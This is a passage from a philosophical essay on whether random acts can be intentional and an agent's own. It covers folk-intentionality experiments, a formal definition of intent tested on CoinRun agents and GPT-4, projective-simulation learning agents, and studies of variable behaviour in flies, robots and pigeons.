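Mele, Moser and Shepherd start with an agent who already has a plan and ask how that plan relates to what happens next. If chance affects which plan Ruth forms, it does so before their conditions apply. Suppose she intends to have vanilla and asks for it. She would correct a server who reached for the chocolate, and she nearly always gets what she orders. She meets all their conditions, even though she might have formed the intention to have chocolate instead.

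The case is harder if Ruth never forms an intention to have vanilla in particular and just reaches for one of the two tubs. According to the Simple View, a person does something intentionally only if they intend to do that very thing. Mele's counterexample is a woman mowing her lawn. Each step she takes is intentional, but she hardly needs a separate intention for each one. By the same reasoning, Ruth's intention to have a flavour she likes could be enough to make taking vanilla intentional.

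Santiago Amaya objects that people are often indifferent to such details. Leaving one out would not be a mistake in carrying out the intention, so he prefers to call these details non-intentional. Ruth would not have made a mistake by taking chocolate either. On Amaya's view, she intentionally took a flavour she liked, but its being vanilla was not part of her intention. Both sides can therefore agree that she did something intentionally, and they disagree only about how specifically we may describe it.

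### What people call intentional

The psychologist Bertram Malle and the philosopher Joshua Knobe studied the ordinary concept of intentional action in 1997. In their first study, people read descriptions of 20 behaviours and rated how intentional each was. Their ratings agreed closely (0.99 on a measure whose maximum is 1), whether or not the instructions defined the term. In a second study, people explained what it means to do something intentionally, and they mentioned desire, belief, intention and awareness. Malle and Knobe added skill as a fifth component because people hesitate to call lucky successes intentional. Chandrashekar, Chan and colleagues (2022) repeated this work in *Revisiting the folk concept of intentionality* and found that people who took the perspective of the person acting gave higher average ratings than people who took an observer's.

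Knobe reported in 2003 that skill has less effect on whether people judge an act intentional when the act is bad. Quillien, in *Luck and intentional action*, repeated Knobe's experiment with 198 participants, each of whom read four stories. A man fires a rifle and hits either the bull's-eye in a contest or his aunt, whose money he hopes to inherit. He is either an expert or a poor shot whose hand slips. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how strongly they agreed that he had hit the bull's-eye or killed his aunt intentionally. The average rating was 6.65 for the expert and 5.19 for the poor shot. The published statistics imply that skill made a difference of about 2.4 points in the contest but only about half a point in the killing. They also imply an average rating of about 4.1 for the poor shot in the contest, near the middle of the scale, so participants as a group did not firmly deny that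 he had hit the bull's-eye intentionally.

Morality may not explain the difference between the stories. Steve Guglielmo and Malle pointed out that participants may think it easier to hit a person than a bull's-eye. Ronald Butler's 1977 puzzle avoids this problem by keeping the odds equal. If Brown hopes to throw a six with a die and does so, we don't say that he threw the six intentionally. But if he loads one chamber of a six-chamber revolver, spins the cylinder, fires at Smith hoping to kill him and succeeds, we say that he killed Smith intentionally. In *The Butler problem revisited*, Thomas Nadelhoffer draws on Knobe's finding to suggest that people may be more willing to call a lucky act intentional when it deserves praise or blame.

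Quillien's second experiment, with 673 participants, included a similar case. Joan pulls a lever that will send an arrow down one of ten paths at random. She hopes to kill Bill, who is standing on path eight, and the arrow goes down path eight and kills him. Participants who rated whether she had killed Bill intentionally gave an average of 6.01, but those who rated whether she had intentionally sent the arrow down path eight gave an average of 2.62. Bill's death and the arrow going down path eight were equally likely, and neither could happen without the other. In a harmless version, Sally presses a button that draws a ball at random and wins a car because the ball is green. The averages were 2.70 for winning the car and 2.20 for getting the green ball.

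Quillien explains such judgments by people's views about causes. People call a result intentional if they think the agent's desire for it was a strong cause of it. A desire is a strong cause only if the result depends on it and the desire would still have led to the result in slightly different circumstances. If Joan had not wanted Bill dead, she would have left the lever alone. But even if she had wanted the arrow to go down path three, she would have pulled the same lever, and the arrow might still have gone down path eight. This is also the difference between Gert's killer and Mike.

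The evidence for this explanation is good but incomplete. Across the twelve conditions in Quillien's three experiments, average ratings of intentionality correlated at 0.98 with average agreement that the result happened because the agent wanted it. The correlation was 0.82 with agreement that the agent knew how to bring the result about, and 0.88 with agreement that the act made it more likely. But participants rated winning the car as slightly more intentional than getting the green ball, even though they thought Sally's desires had about equally little to do with each (2.22 for the car and 2.20 for the ball).

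The third experiment, with 142 participants, comes closest to testing a choice made by chance. Liz wants a green gumball and presses a button marked G, which normally draws a gumball at random from a container of mostly green ones. In some stories she knows this, and in others she doesn't know what the buttons do and picks one at random. In some stories the machine also draws from the wrong container. She gets a green gumball in every story. Participants rated whether she got it intentionally, averaging 4.88 when she knew what the button did and 2.91 when she didn't.

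The lower rating doesn't show that people would deny Ruth took vanilla intentionally. Liz picks at random because she doesn't know what the buttons do, while Ruth knows what is in both tubs and would be happy with either. Participants also rated whether Liz got the gumball intentionally, not whether she pressed the button intentionally. None of Quillien's experiments includes an agent who chooses between equally good options and knows what each will lead to.

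### A formal definition of intent

In *The Reasons that Agents Act*, Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024) propose that, roughly, an agent intends to cause an outcome if another action would be just as good once it was guaranteed to cause the same outcome. For example, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, and the fire also destroys a neighbour's car. If he were going to get the money anyway, leaving the garage alone would be just as good, so he intends to get the money. If the car were going to be destroyed anyway, he would still need to burn down the garage to get the money, so he doesn't intend to destroy the car.

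The full definition compares the agent's policy π with an alternative policy π′. It requires that

E[*U* under π] ≤ E[*U* under π′, with *Y* guaranteed in *W*]

Here E[*U*] is the expected value to the agent, *Y* is a set of outcomes, and *W* is the set of settings in which we guarantee them. A setting fixes how every chance factor turns out. We guarantee an outcome by giving it the value it would have had under π. Both sets must be as small as possible, which excludes side effects and results that would have happened anyway. For example, a spy who tries to signal a submarine towards a minefield has not intentionally sent it there if the signal never arrives and the submarine goes there by chance.

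Policies in this framework are deterministic, but an agent can act by chance if its policy uses a private random number. Suppose vanilla is again worth 1 to Ruth and chocolate 0. She draws a number from 1 to 100 and orders vanilla if it is 88 or lower, so her policy has an expected value of 0.88. Always ordering chocolate would be worth 0, but it would also be worth 0.88 if we guaranteed her vanilla on those 88 numbers whatever she ordered. No smaller guarantee would make it worth as much, so by this comparison she intends to get vanilla each time she draws one of those numbers. Guaranteeing chocolate for the other twelve numbers would add nothing, so she doesn't intend to get chocolate when she draws one of them. We reach these verdicts about particular draws by comparing whole policies. She never intends the number itself, because no policy of hers affects it.

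If both flavours are worth 1 to her, always ordering chocolate is already as good as her own policy, so by that comparison she doesn't intend to get vanilla. But if the alternative is leaving without ice cream, which is worth 0, leaving would be as good only if we guaranteed her, on every visit, the flavour she gets. By this comparison, she does intend to get vanilla when she gets it. The definition requires only one suitable alternative, so the verdict depends on which alternatives we allow, as it did with contrastive explanations.

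The definition also implies that people who buy lottery tickets intend to win. If a ticket is worth buying to someone, then guaranteeing them the prize in the settings where it wins, even if they don't buy it, would make not buying it just as good. This need not conflict with Mele and Moser, because Ward and colleagues distinguish the intention with which an agent acts from intentional action. A lottery winner bought the ticket in order to win but did not win intentionally.

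Ward and colleagues also propose a test that requires no knowledge of what an agent values, in which we guarantee the outcome and see whether the agent changes its policy. They apply it to earlier experiments with CoinRun, a video game in which the player collects a coin. An agent trained only on levels with the coin at the far right kept running to the end even when researchers put the coin directly in front of it, so it had not intended to get the coin. An agent trained with coins in various places stopped heading for the end when the coin was in front of it, so it passed the test.

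Ward and colleagues also gave GPT-4, an older language model, a message from someone who thought they were having a heart attack and asked whether to chew aspirin. GPT-4 told them to call for help and not to treat themselves. When the message added that an ambulance was on its way, GPT-4 recommended the aspirin. Ward and colleagues took this as evidence that GPT-4 had intended to get the person to seek help. But a model that samples its replies can answer the same message in different ways, so a tester has to compare how often each kind of reply occurs with and without the statement that an ambulance is coming.

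### Whether the cat jumps in order to get warm

A projective simulation agent can be reliable enough to satisfy Shepherd. The agent defending the doors blocked about 96 per cent of attacks in the long run. It is harder to say whether such an agent has a plan. For Shepherd, a plan has to represent something as to be done and move the agent towards doing it, partly because of what the plan represents. A plan can have just one step, so the clip for jumping might count as the cat's plan to jump when it becomes active. But nothing in the cat's memory represents jumping as a way to get warm. The memory of warmth leads to the jump because that sequence has earned rewards.

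We can apply Ward and colleagues' test to the simplest version of the model, in which the sight of the desk is connected directly to the actions. Suppose that after training, the connection to jumping has strength 11 and the connection to walking away has strength 1, so the cat jumps with probability 11/12. Now the floor becomes as warm as the desk, and the cat gets a reward of 1 whatever it does. If it had been jumping only to get warm, it would have no reason left to jump. But it still sees the same desk, so it jumps with the same probability.

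Further experience doesn't necessarily change this. After the next reward, the probability of jumping will be 12/13 if the cat jumped and 11/13 if it walked away. Weighted by how likely each is, these average exactly 11/12, so a cat that doesn't forget will on average keep its preference for jumping indefinitely. Forgetting makes the preference fade slowly towards even odds.

The cat therefore fails because it learned a habit from rewards but has no aim that the habit serves. The tags in the more refined model don't change this, since they don't record what the reward was. More varied training would help. If the cat could feel how warm the floor was, and jumping had earned rewards only when the floor was cold, it would learn to jump mainly when the floor was cold. It would then pass this test, as the second CoinRun agent did, but it might fail if warmth became available in a way it had never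 experienced.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions Kim Sterelny's argument that a drive sometimes explains an animal's behaviour as well as a desire does. A drive need not represent anything, but on the standard view, intentional action involves states that represent goals and that the agent can combine in reasoning. The simple cat seems to have only drives. It could still be an agent of a more basic kind, which is all that Müller and Briegel set out to show.

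Removing the randomness would not give the cat an intention. A cat that always followed its strongest connection would jump every time it saw the desk, even after the floor had become as warm as the desk.

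## Whether learning history makes a random act the agent's own

Suppose two cats have had exactly the same past, so they have the same memories and the connections between those memories have the same strengths. Both see a sunny desk, and each has a 6/7 chance of jumping onto it. One jumps and the other leaves. Müller and Briegel hold that each cat's walk through memory is its own because its past shaped the network in which the walk takes place. But the cats share that past, so it explains only why each had a 6/7 chance of jumping, not why they acted differently.

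This gap would refute the view if an act belonged to an agent only when something about the agent explained why it did that act rather than the alternative. The argument from missing contrast did not establish this requirement. Each act may still belong to the cat that did it, and the cats' shared past may be part of the reason. But there is still a problem, because if a cat's past explains only the probability of its act, the past seems to make only that probability the cat's own. Defenders of the view need to show that learning also contributes to the particular act.

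Müller and Briegel also appeal to the feedback that follows each act, and they think debates about free will have badly neglected this longer timescale. But later feedback can't make the jump the cat's own, because a cat that died on landing would get no feedback and would still have jumped.

### What learning sets up

When a room cools and the heating comes on, the fall in temperature triggers the heating. An electrician's earlier wiring explains why a fall in temperature turns on the heating and not the lights. In *Explaining Behavior* (1988), the philosopher Fred Dretske called the first kind of cause a triggering cause and the second a structuring cause. He thought that learning is a structuring cause of an animal's behavior, because it explains why a trigger produces one movement and not another.

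Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, sets out Dretske's conditions for an action. An internal state of the agent must vary with a feature of its surroundings. The agent must learn to behave in a certain way when it is in that state, partly because the state varies with that feature. For example, a bird's visual system enters a certain state whenever a red pellet is in view. The bird pecks at things as it explores, finds that red pellets taste good, and comes to peck whenever it is in that state. Dretske would say that the state has become the bird's belief that there is a red pellet in front of it, and that the pecking is an action. The scarlet gilia, a plant whose flowers change colour at the height of summer, must also have an internal state that varies with the season. But its change of colour is not an action, because it never learned to respond to that state.

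These conditions don't mention chance, but we can extend them to a process that involves it. Suppose the electrician's wiring is poor and the heating comes on only nine times in ten. On a cold morning when it does come on, the wiring helped cause that, as well as giving it a 90 per cent chance of happening. Similarly, suppose the cat remembers the warmth of the desk and jumps, using a connection that earlier rewards had strengthened. Its learning then helped cause this jump. Learning therefore contributes to the act as well as to the tendency, although it doesn't explain why the cat didn't walk away.

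An agent's learning history can make a random act its own only if the act used a connection that learning had strengthened. In the cat with the simple memory, the sight of the desk leads directly to a movement. If the cat forgets nothing, ten rewards for jumping raise the strength of the connection to jumping from 1 to 11 and leave the connection to walking away at 1, so the cat walks away one time in twelve. When it does, it follows a connection that no reward has strengthened. Its learning explains why it seldom walks away, but it made each such act less likely.

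Even the jumps are not entirely due to learning, because the connection to jumping had some strength from the start. After *n* rewards for jumping, the cat behaves exactly as if it did what it had learned with probability *n*/(*n* + 2) and otherwise chose with even odds, like an untrained cat. That probability is a third after one reward and five-sixths after ten. It is a rough measure of how much of the cat's behaviour comes from its history, though it doesn't divide the individual jumps into learned and unlearned ones.

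### Owning the mechanism

Räz (2016), in *The Necessity of Learning for Agency*, uses the projective simulation agent to defend the stronger claim that nothing can be an agent without having learned. He argues that agency requires control, which an agent has to acquire by learning. Because the model contains no representation of reasons or intentions, Räz requires the agent to own only the mechanism that leads to its actions, not its reasons. He tries to keep this account independent of the dispute about determinism, since the model could run in a deterministic or an indeterministic world.

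Räz compares several defenders in the game where an attacker shows an arrow before moving. One blocks every attack from the first round, because its designers connected each arrow to the correct move. Another chooses at random, cannot learn, and never stops blocking half the attacks. Räz thinks that neither owns its mechanism. The learning defender starts out like the random one, but its probabilities come to depend on its own encounters with attackers. The probabilities are then no longer up to the designers, and Räz concludes that they are up to the defender.

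Räz says that a real learner's mechanism must itself be able to change through contact with the environment. Being influenced by the past is not enough. He imagines another defender that repeats a move if it worked and switches if it failed. It copes well even when the arrows change their meaning, but its designers have fixed what it does after every possible sequence of events, so Räz denies that it is even a candidate agent.

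The contrast is less sharp than Räz suggests. The designers of the learning defender also chose a rule that covers every possible sequence of events, though theirs gives probabilities instead of moves. Räz accepts that the designers still choose the learning rule and the structure of the memory, and he thinks an agent gains control as they hand over more of these choices. His better argument is that the designers of a learning agent need to know less. In one task, an agent moves through a maze and gets a reward only when it reaches the goal. To program the best route for every possible maze, designers would need a database that grows exponentially with the number of squares, but the learning agent doesn't need one. At first it reaches the goal by accident after hundreds of steps, and the reward strengthens its most recent moves more than its earlier ones. After training, it needs about 15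 steps, while the shortest route has 14.

Nobody gave the agent that route, so its designers can't claim to have chosen it, but this doesn't show that the agent chose it. A stream's course down a hillside is also unplanned and shaped by the stream's earlier flow, yet the stream doesn't choose it.

### Learning from what an act leads to

According to Butlin, an agent pursues goals, so it can do better or worse by a standard that is not arbitrary, and a stream can't. Having a function is not enough for agency, since the heart has one and is not an agent. He also thinks Dretske's conditions are too easy to meet. AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, learned to sort pictures into 1,000 categories. Training connected one of its internal patterns to the label "panda" because that pattern occurred with pictures of pandas. This meets Dretske's conditions, but AlexNet doesn't seem to pursue any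 goals.

In Butlin's view, an agent has to learn to produce its outputs because of what they lead to. AlexNet's label for one picture has no effect on which picture comes next. In reinforcement learning, where a system learns from rewards, an action can change the situation in which the system acts next. One method, Q-learning, estimates the total future reward *Q*(*s*, *a*) that the system can expect if it takes action *a* in situation *s*. After each action, it adjusts the estimate in the direction of

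*R* + *γQ*(*s′*, *a′*) − *Q*(*s*, *a*)

Here *R* is the immediate reward, *s′* is the new situation, *a′* is the best action available there, and *γ* reduces the value of later rewards. Suppose a cat that learns in this way gets no reward for jumping onto a chair, but can reach a warm shelf worth 10 from there. If *γ* is 0.9 and the cat's estimate for jumping onto the chair is still 0, the formula gives 0 + 0.9 × 10 − 0 = 9. The estimate rises, and the cat becomes more likely to jump onto the chair because the chair leads to the shelf.

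This condition separates projective simulation agents that Räz treats alike. The defender's moves don't affect which arrow it sees next, so it resembles a system that learns which of several slot machines pays best. Butlin says that such systems are not generally agents. The agent in the maze probably meets the condition, since it learns to make moves that bring it closer to a later reward.

Butlin (2023), in *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency*, argues that artificial reinforcement learners in general meet plausible conditions for minimal agency, and that some can also act for reasons, which requires searching ahead with a model of their environment. R-Max, which Butlin describes in the earlier paper, searches ahead in this way. It records which situation each action is likely to lead to and how much reward to expect there, works out the results of every sequence of actions up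 to a fixed length, and begins the best one.

The cat with the simple memory doesn't search ahead, which is why it went on jumping after the floor had become as warm as the desk. A system that searched ahead would lose its reason to jump as soon as its model included the warm floor. If it rated two sequences of actions equally good, it could pick one at random and still take the first step because of what it expected the sequence to bring about. So chance in the final choice doesn't prevent a system from acting for reasons in Butlin's sense.

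### Shaping one's own probabilities

In *Free Will and Luck* (2006), Mele offers libertarians an answer to his own puzzle about the two Joes. On this answer, Joe bears some responsibility for how likely he is to give in to a temptation now, because he has given in or resisted before, has seen the results, and could have learned from them. Even if whether he gives in this time is a matter of luck, his past choices helped set the odds.

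The obvious objection is that Joe's earlier decisions were undetermined too, and that he made the first of them before he had influenced the odds of any decision. Mele replies that a small child's first free decisions concern minor matters, such as whether to snatch a toy, and that we expect little of a child that age. He thinks the child can be slightly responsible for such a decision even though luck played a part. These decisions then begin to affect the probabilities of the child's later decisions, and responsibility grows gradually as the child learns. Kane also traces responsibility back to earlier undetermined choices, but his self-forming actions are rare struggles between strong motives, whereas Mele's account starts with trivial decisions.

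Shaping one's own probabilities doesn't always reduce the role of luck. Take the untrained cat with strengths of 1 and 1, and suppose it enjoys both jumping and walking away, so that each earns a reward of 1. Whichever it does first becomes twice as likely as the other. In this process, known as Pólya's urn, every possible number of jumps from 0 to 100 is equally likely after 100 acts. Some cats will almost always jump and others hardly ever will, though they started out alike and lived in identical surroundings. Each cat formed its habit by its own acts, as Mele's proposal requires, but which habit it formed depended on how the first few acts happened to turn out. If only jumping earned a reward, all the cats would come to jump, and we would trace the habit to the rewards instead.

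Something can be ours even if we aren't its ultimate source. Nobody chooses their native language, for example, but what they say in it is still their own. So a random act could still be the agent's own even if, as a critic could object, appealing to learning history only moves the luck into the past.

### Four hard cases

The table gives the verdicts that these views support. Some are inferences, since not every author discusses every case, and Mele's proposal concerns responsibility.

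| View | Someone else chose the rewards | Exact copy with no past | First random act | Rare lapse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dretske | An action, if the agent learned it | Not an action | Not an action | An action only if learning set up the connection it used |
| Mele | The agent still helped to shape its odds | The copy has not shaped its odds | A child can be slightly responsible for it | The agent helped to shape the odds of a lapse |
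| Räz | A rudimentary action | Not an action | Not an action | An action, because the agent owns the mechanism |
| Müller and Briegel | An action, if it makes sense for the agent | Left open | Left open | An action, if the agent's own considerations led to it |
| Butlin | An action, if the agent learned from what its acts lead to | Not an action at first | Not yet an action | An action to the extent that learning explains it |

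### Rewards that someone else chose

In *Reinforcement Learning and the Limits of Moral Responsibility*, the philosopher and psychiatrist Chandra Sripada argues that no reinforcement learner can be truly morally responsible for what it does, because a designer or biology has to specify in advance what counts as a reward. If an agent gets a reward for cheese and none for grapes, it might choose grapes by mistake or through ignorance, but it can't choose them knowingly and competently. It can't learn to want grapes more either, because its learning uses those rewards as the standard of success. A second system that learned which rewards to adopt would need its own standard, which a designer or biology would also have to specify. Making the agent sometimes choose at random wouldn't help, since this would only make it less predictable.

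Sripada thinks it is plausible that people are reinforcement learners too, in which case the conclusion applies to everyone. Even if he is right about responsibility, an act can be attributed to an agent that didn't choose what it finds rewarding. Cats don't choose to like warmth, but when a cat jumps onto a warm desk, the jump is clearly something the cat does.

A trainer who rewards a cat for jumping has to wait until it jumps, so the habit comes partly from what the cat has done. An engineer who could set the connection's strength directly to 11 would produce the same habit in another cat without that cat having done anything. Mele would say that only the trained cat had a part in shaping its odds, and for Dretske and Räz only the trained cat's jumps are actions. But the two cats behave the same way and can learn equally well from what happens next, so it's hard to believe that only one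 of them is acting when it jumps.

### A copy with no past

The standard example of an agent without a past is the swampman, an exact replica of a living adult that forms by chance in a swamp. Butlin accepts that a swampman would not immediately be an agent. Suppose a replica of the trained cat forms in the same way. It has strengths of 11 and 1 but has never seen a desk. It jumps, corrects its balance as it lands, and can learn from what follows. If agency requires past learning, the original cat acts when it jumps but the replica does not, even though both go through the same process.

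Butlin's reason is that goals depend on history. According to a widely held theory, biological functions do too, so hearts have the function of pumping blood because natural selection preserved them for doing so. Similarly, Butlin argues, a learner has a goal because learning preserved the behaviour that brought it more reward, and a copy without a past has no goal for its jump to serve. Butlin also denies goals to a system that designers train to imitate a reinforcement learner by showing it the right output for every situation. It may behave identically to the learner, but its training never took account of what its outputs lead to. This verdict is easier to accept than the one about the copy, because the imitator repeats solutions that something else worked out and may be unable to find new ones, whereas the copied cat can do everything the original can.

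Butlin also thinks that systems become agents gradually, as learning explains more of what they do. On the rough measure above, an untrained cat's own learning explains half its behaviour after two rewards. The copy starts with a total strength of 12, none of it acquired by learning, so it would need twelve rewards to reach the same point. So although the copy behaves like an experienced cat from the start, it would become an agent more slowly than an untrained cat. This suggests that learning is usually how systems get the abilities that agency requires, but that a history of learning is not part of agency itself.

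History still affects how we can explain an act. If a cat with richer memories is copied and the original walks away, we can explain this by saying that it remembers its owner brushing it off the desk. The copy has the same pattern in its head, but nobody has ever brushed it off a desk, so at most it seems to remember this. The copy may therefore lack one of the original's reasons without being any less of an agent. Müller and Briegel can accept this, because they don't claim that an agent must act on its own considerations.

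### The first random act

When the learning defender makes its first move, its designers have already fixed what it can perceive, what it can do and how likely each move is. A random draw then selects the move. Räz concludes that this move is not an action. He takes a similar view of people, who he thinks are not agents at birth but become agents by affecting the world and noticing how it responds.

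Some learners never get past this stage. In one version of the game, each arrow has a colour the agent has never seen. A basic agent treats every arrow as new, so what it has learned never applies and it goes on moving at random. An agent that can sort the arrows by direction learns what to do. Räz calls the basic agent only a potential agent, since it could learn if the colours came up again. On his view, whether something acts therefore depends partly on its environment.

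Müller and Briegel's own example poses a difficulty for the view that learned probabilities make a random act the agent's own. Their cat is equally likely to take each branch in its memory, as if no reward had yet affected it, so its past shows only in what it remembers. If the cat still walks away of its own accord, as they maintain, then the act is its own because of the memory that led to it, and the strengths of the connections matter little.

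The first act also raises a general problem, because either an agent's earliest random movements are not its acts, and its habits grew out of things it didn't do, or they are its acts, and a random act can belong to an agent that has learned nothing. Räz takes the first option, which is less strange than it sounds. Talking grows out of infants' babble, and nobody denies that it is something people do. Mele's view of children only looks like the second option, because a child old enough to decide whether to snatch a toy already wants things and has learned a great deal. The child hasn't yet shaped itself by free decisions, but its first one is still very different from the first output of an untrained network, so Räz could agree that the child acts.

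### Lapses and slips

In *The Fallibility Paradox*, Sripada (2019) describes Fei, who performs a demanding task 1,000 times and is deeply committed to getting it right. She sees colour names printed in ink of a different colour, and must respond to either the word or the ink while ignoring the other. She makes four errors. People usually get between 5 and 10 per cent of such trials wrong. Incentives lower the error rate, but virtually nobody is perfect over a long experiment. In the models Sripada draws on, a noisy process drifts towards one response or the other. Attention pushes it strongly towards the correct response, but the noise occasionally carries it to the wrong one.

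Sripada argues against the theory that people are responsible for what they do when the process behind it responds to reasons. Fei's process responds to reasons extremely well on every trial, so the theory implies that she is responsible for her four errors, even though she could not have avoided making a few. He thinks this is wrong, and prefers a view on which responsibility depends on whether an act expresses what the person values, as Fei's correct answers do but her errors don't.

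If owning the mechanism is what matters, as Räz holds, all 1,000 answers are Fei's, because the same mechanism produced them. That seems right for attribution. She gave the four wrong answers, which is different from having a spasm in her jaw. She answered on purpose but got the answer wrong without meaning to, like the person who spilled coffee believing it was tea. Mele's proposal adds little here. Fei may have practised until errors became as rare as she could make them. If she shaped the odds of an error, she deserves credit for how low they are.

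In other lapses, an older habit replaces newer behaviour. Amaya's examples in *Out of Habit* are writing the wrong year on a cheque in early January and setting off for your old home just after moving. In a slip, he says, a person acts with an intention but inadvertently does something other than what they intended. The person heading for their old home knows the new address, but this belief doesn't guide where they go. In *The Argument from Slips*, Amaya compares such cases to perceptual illusions, because at the time the person can't tell them from successful actions.

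The driver learned the turn towards the old house, perhaps over many years, but has taken the new route only a few times. If a history of learning were enough to make an act intentional, the wrong turn would be more intentional than the right one. The learning defender also goes wrong when the arrows change their meaning. In one simulation that Räz discusses, its success rate fell from over 90 per cent to under 10 because it kept doing what it had learned. But the defender had no way of knowing about the change, so it made a mistake rather than a slip, whereas the driver has an up-to-date belief and an intention that the old habit defeats. A history of learning can therefore help to make a movement the agent's, but it can't make the movement intentional.

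Unlike Fei and the driver, the cat that walks away one time in twelve has no aim that walking away defeats and no habit of walking away. If its memory links the sight of the desk directly to a movement, nothing in its past or its present process favours walking away.

### Accepting some chance within the act

Carstensen (2021), in *Freedom and Chance*, argues that the problem of luck forces us either to give up the idea of free will for undetermined agents or to accept that freedom includes some randomness. He chooses the second option. He also reports an experiment whose results suggest that most people already think of free will as compatible with chance but not with determinism.

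In his view, undetermined agents get an important kind of control from their ability to make recursive decisions, which are decisions about their own motives. For example, someone who often loses her temper might decide to become more patient and work at this until she rarely loses her temper. Mele's proposal covers any past conduct that affects the agent's present odds, but here the agent changes those odds on purpose. The cat's habits also change as a result of what it does, but it can't set out to change them.

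The decision to become more patient may itself be undetermined. Two people with the same past and temper could differ in whether they make it, and ten years later one might be calm and the other still shouting. Carstensen accepts that some luck remains, and concludes that free will and agency come in degrees.

We face a similar choice about attribution. If an act belongs to an agent only when the agent's past rules out every alternative, then no undetermined act belongs to anyone, and learning can change that only by removing the chance altogether. If we drop that requirement, a history of learning makes the tendency the agent's own. It also makes the typical act the agent's own, because the connections that learning strengthened are among the causes of that act. It doesn't do this for the first random act, or for a lapse along a connection that learning never strengthened.

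A lapse of that kind can still be the agent's own if the process that led to it is. Fei was trying to answer, and a cat with richer memories may walk away because it remembers being brushed off, even if it rarely thinks of that. The agent whose memory links what it sees directly to what it does has no such process. Its learning supports the claim that its usual moves are its own, but when it does something it has never learned to do, neither its history nor its deliberation gives us a reason to call the movement an act.

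## Evidence from animals and people who vary their behaviour

Someone who works at becoming more patient changes the odds of her own outbursts, although she can't control every one. Animals may similarly influence how random their behaviour is. If a rat can become more or less predictable as circumstances require, then the degree of randomness is partly up to the rat, even if no single outcome is. Biologists and psychologists have looked for this kind of regulation in flies, pigeons, rats and people.

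### Flies with nothing to respond to

In *Order in Spontaneous Behavior*, Maye, Hsieh and colleagues (2007) glued fruit flies to small hooks and hung each one in the middle of a drum. The fly flew on the spot for 30 minutes while a meter recorded how hard it tried to turn. For 13 flies the drum was blank, evenly lit and motionless, so nothing they saw could prompt a turn, and trying to turn didn't change what they saw. Two other groups of 13 could rotate the drum by trying to turn. One group saw a single black stripe and the other saw an even pattern of dashes. The flies in the blank drum made sudden turns too.

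If noise in the brain had set off these turns at a constant average rate, the gaps between turns would have followed a well-known distribution. The flies had too many long gaps for that. Noise whose rate itself drifts at random can produce enough long gaps, so Maye and colleagues also shuffled the order of the gaps, which shouldn't matter if the order carries no information. Shuffling made a clear difference to the flies' series but not to a computer-generated series with a drifting rate. A nonlinear model, which allows effects out of proportion to their causes, also forecast a fly's turning better than a linear one.

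Maye and colleagues conclude that an unstable mechanism in the fly's brain helps to produce the turns by amplifying tiny differences. Such amplification can make behaviour unpredictable even if no chance is involved. A simple example is a rule that doubles a number between 0 and 1, drops whatever stands before the decimal point, and repeats. A difference of one millionth between two starting numbers grows to about a half in 19 steps. If a fly turned left whenever the number was below a half and right otherwise, anyone who knew the starting number only approximately would soon be unable to predict its turns.

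Maye and colleagues call the flies' behaviour indeterministic, by which they mean that it can't be predicted exactly. They say the process behind it may well be deterministic, though they think some noise contributes. Their results count against simple noise as the whole explanation, but don't settle whether the process is deterministic.

Björn Brembs, one of the co-authors, uses these results in a biological account of free will. *Towards a scientific concept of free will as a biological trait* (Brembs 2010) treats free will as something that animals have to different degrees, and combines this view with a two-stage model like Dennett's. Brembs calls a behaviour an action rather than a response if no stimulus triggers it, or if its timing or strength varies too widely for "response" to be a useful word. Each turn in the blank drum was an action by this standard.

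The standard is too easy to meet. One of Brembs's examples is a leech's nervous system that experimenters have removed from the body. The same electrical stimulus sometimes triggers the neural pattern for swimming and sometimes the one for crawling, but a nervous system without a body can't swim or crawl. Brembs also argues that flies and leeches could have done otherwise, because they behave differently in identical environments. But van Inwagen's reruns start from an identical state of the whole universe, including the agent's brain, and no experiment has recreated that.

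Brembs has better evidence that flies adjust their own variability. An untrained fly in the drum turns left and right about equally often. If a heat beam comes on whenever it turns left, it learns to keep to the right. The fly can't know in advance that its turning controls the heat, so it has to try different movements to find out which ones matter. Variation is thus one way for an animal to learn what it can control. Brembs adds that a fly narrows its behaviour more slowly while it is learning about an outside cue, which keeps it flexible in case its surroundings change.

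He also describes an experiment in which Quinn and colleagues trained flies to avoid an odour, separated those that avoided it from those that didn't, and tested both groups again. Each group split in the same proportions as the flies had in the first test. If only some flies had learned, nearly all of the first group and hardly any of the second should have avoided the odour in the retest. Training had apparently given every fly a new probability of avoiding the odour, much as rewards do for Müller and Briegel's cat.

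### Varied behaviour without randomness

Martius, Der and Ay (2013), in *Information Driven Self-Organization of Complex Robotic Behaviors*, simulated robots that kept changing their behaviour without using random numbers. A small neural network turned readings from a robot's joints into motor commands. A fixed rule constantly adjusted the network with a single goal, which was to increase how much information the robot's past readings gave about its next ones. This quantity is low for a robot that lies still, because its readings contain little information, and low for one that thrashes about, because its past readings don't help to predict the next. The rule therefore favours movement that is varied but orderly.

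Martius and colleagues put a humanoid robot with 17 movable joints on flat ground, on a bungee cord, on a high bar and in a narrow pit, for 40 minutes at a time. Patterns of movement appeared, repeated for a while and gave way to others. The robot's network developed differently in each setting, but similarly in runs in the same setting that differed only in starting pose. Another robot, a flexible ring, rolled along, climbed over an obstacle and reversed when it hit a wall. It stopped when the researchers switched off the rule that adjusted its network.

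Martius and colleagues write that the source of such variation in simulated robots looks "indecipherable" to an observer, as it does in animals, and suggest that animals may produce variation in a similar way. The simulations can show only that this is possible, but that is enough to mean we cannot infer indeterminism from how varied an animal's behaviour looks.

They also hold, contrary to Müller and Briegel, that a random number generator is alien to an agent, and that an agent is truly autonomous only if it varies its actions by its own internal laws. But they chose the law that their robots follow, and the robots had no more say in it than they would have had in a random number. In Müller and Briegel's model, learning at least gives the agent some influence over what the random numbers lead to.

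### Rewarding pigeons for variety

Unexplained variation is common. For example, *Foraging animals use dynamic Bayesian updating to model meta-uncertainty in environment representations* reports that animals' individual decisions varied in ways that models of their behaviour could not capture. Such variation might be noise, or it might only reflect what the researchers didn't know. To find out whether animals regulate it, experimenters have to reward it.

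In 1985, Page and Neuringer rewarded pigeons for varying their pecks. In each trial a pigeon pecked eight times, choosing a left or a right key each time, which allows 256 sequences. It got food only if its sequence differed from each of its previous five, and otherwise had to wait through a short time-out. The birds produced highly varied sequences and earned food on most trials. In a control condition, food came on the same trials as before, whatever the birds pecked, and they tended to repeat pecks on one key.

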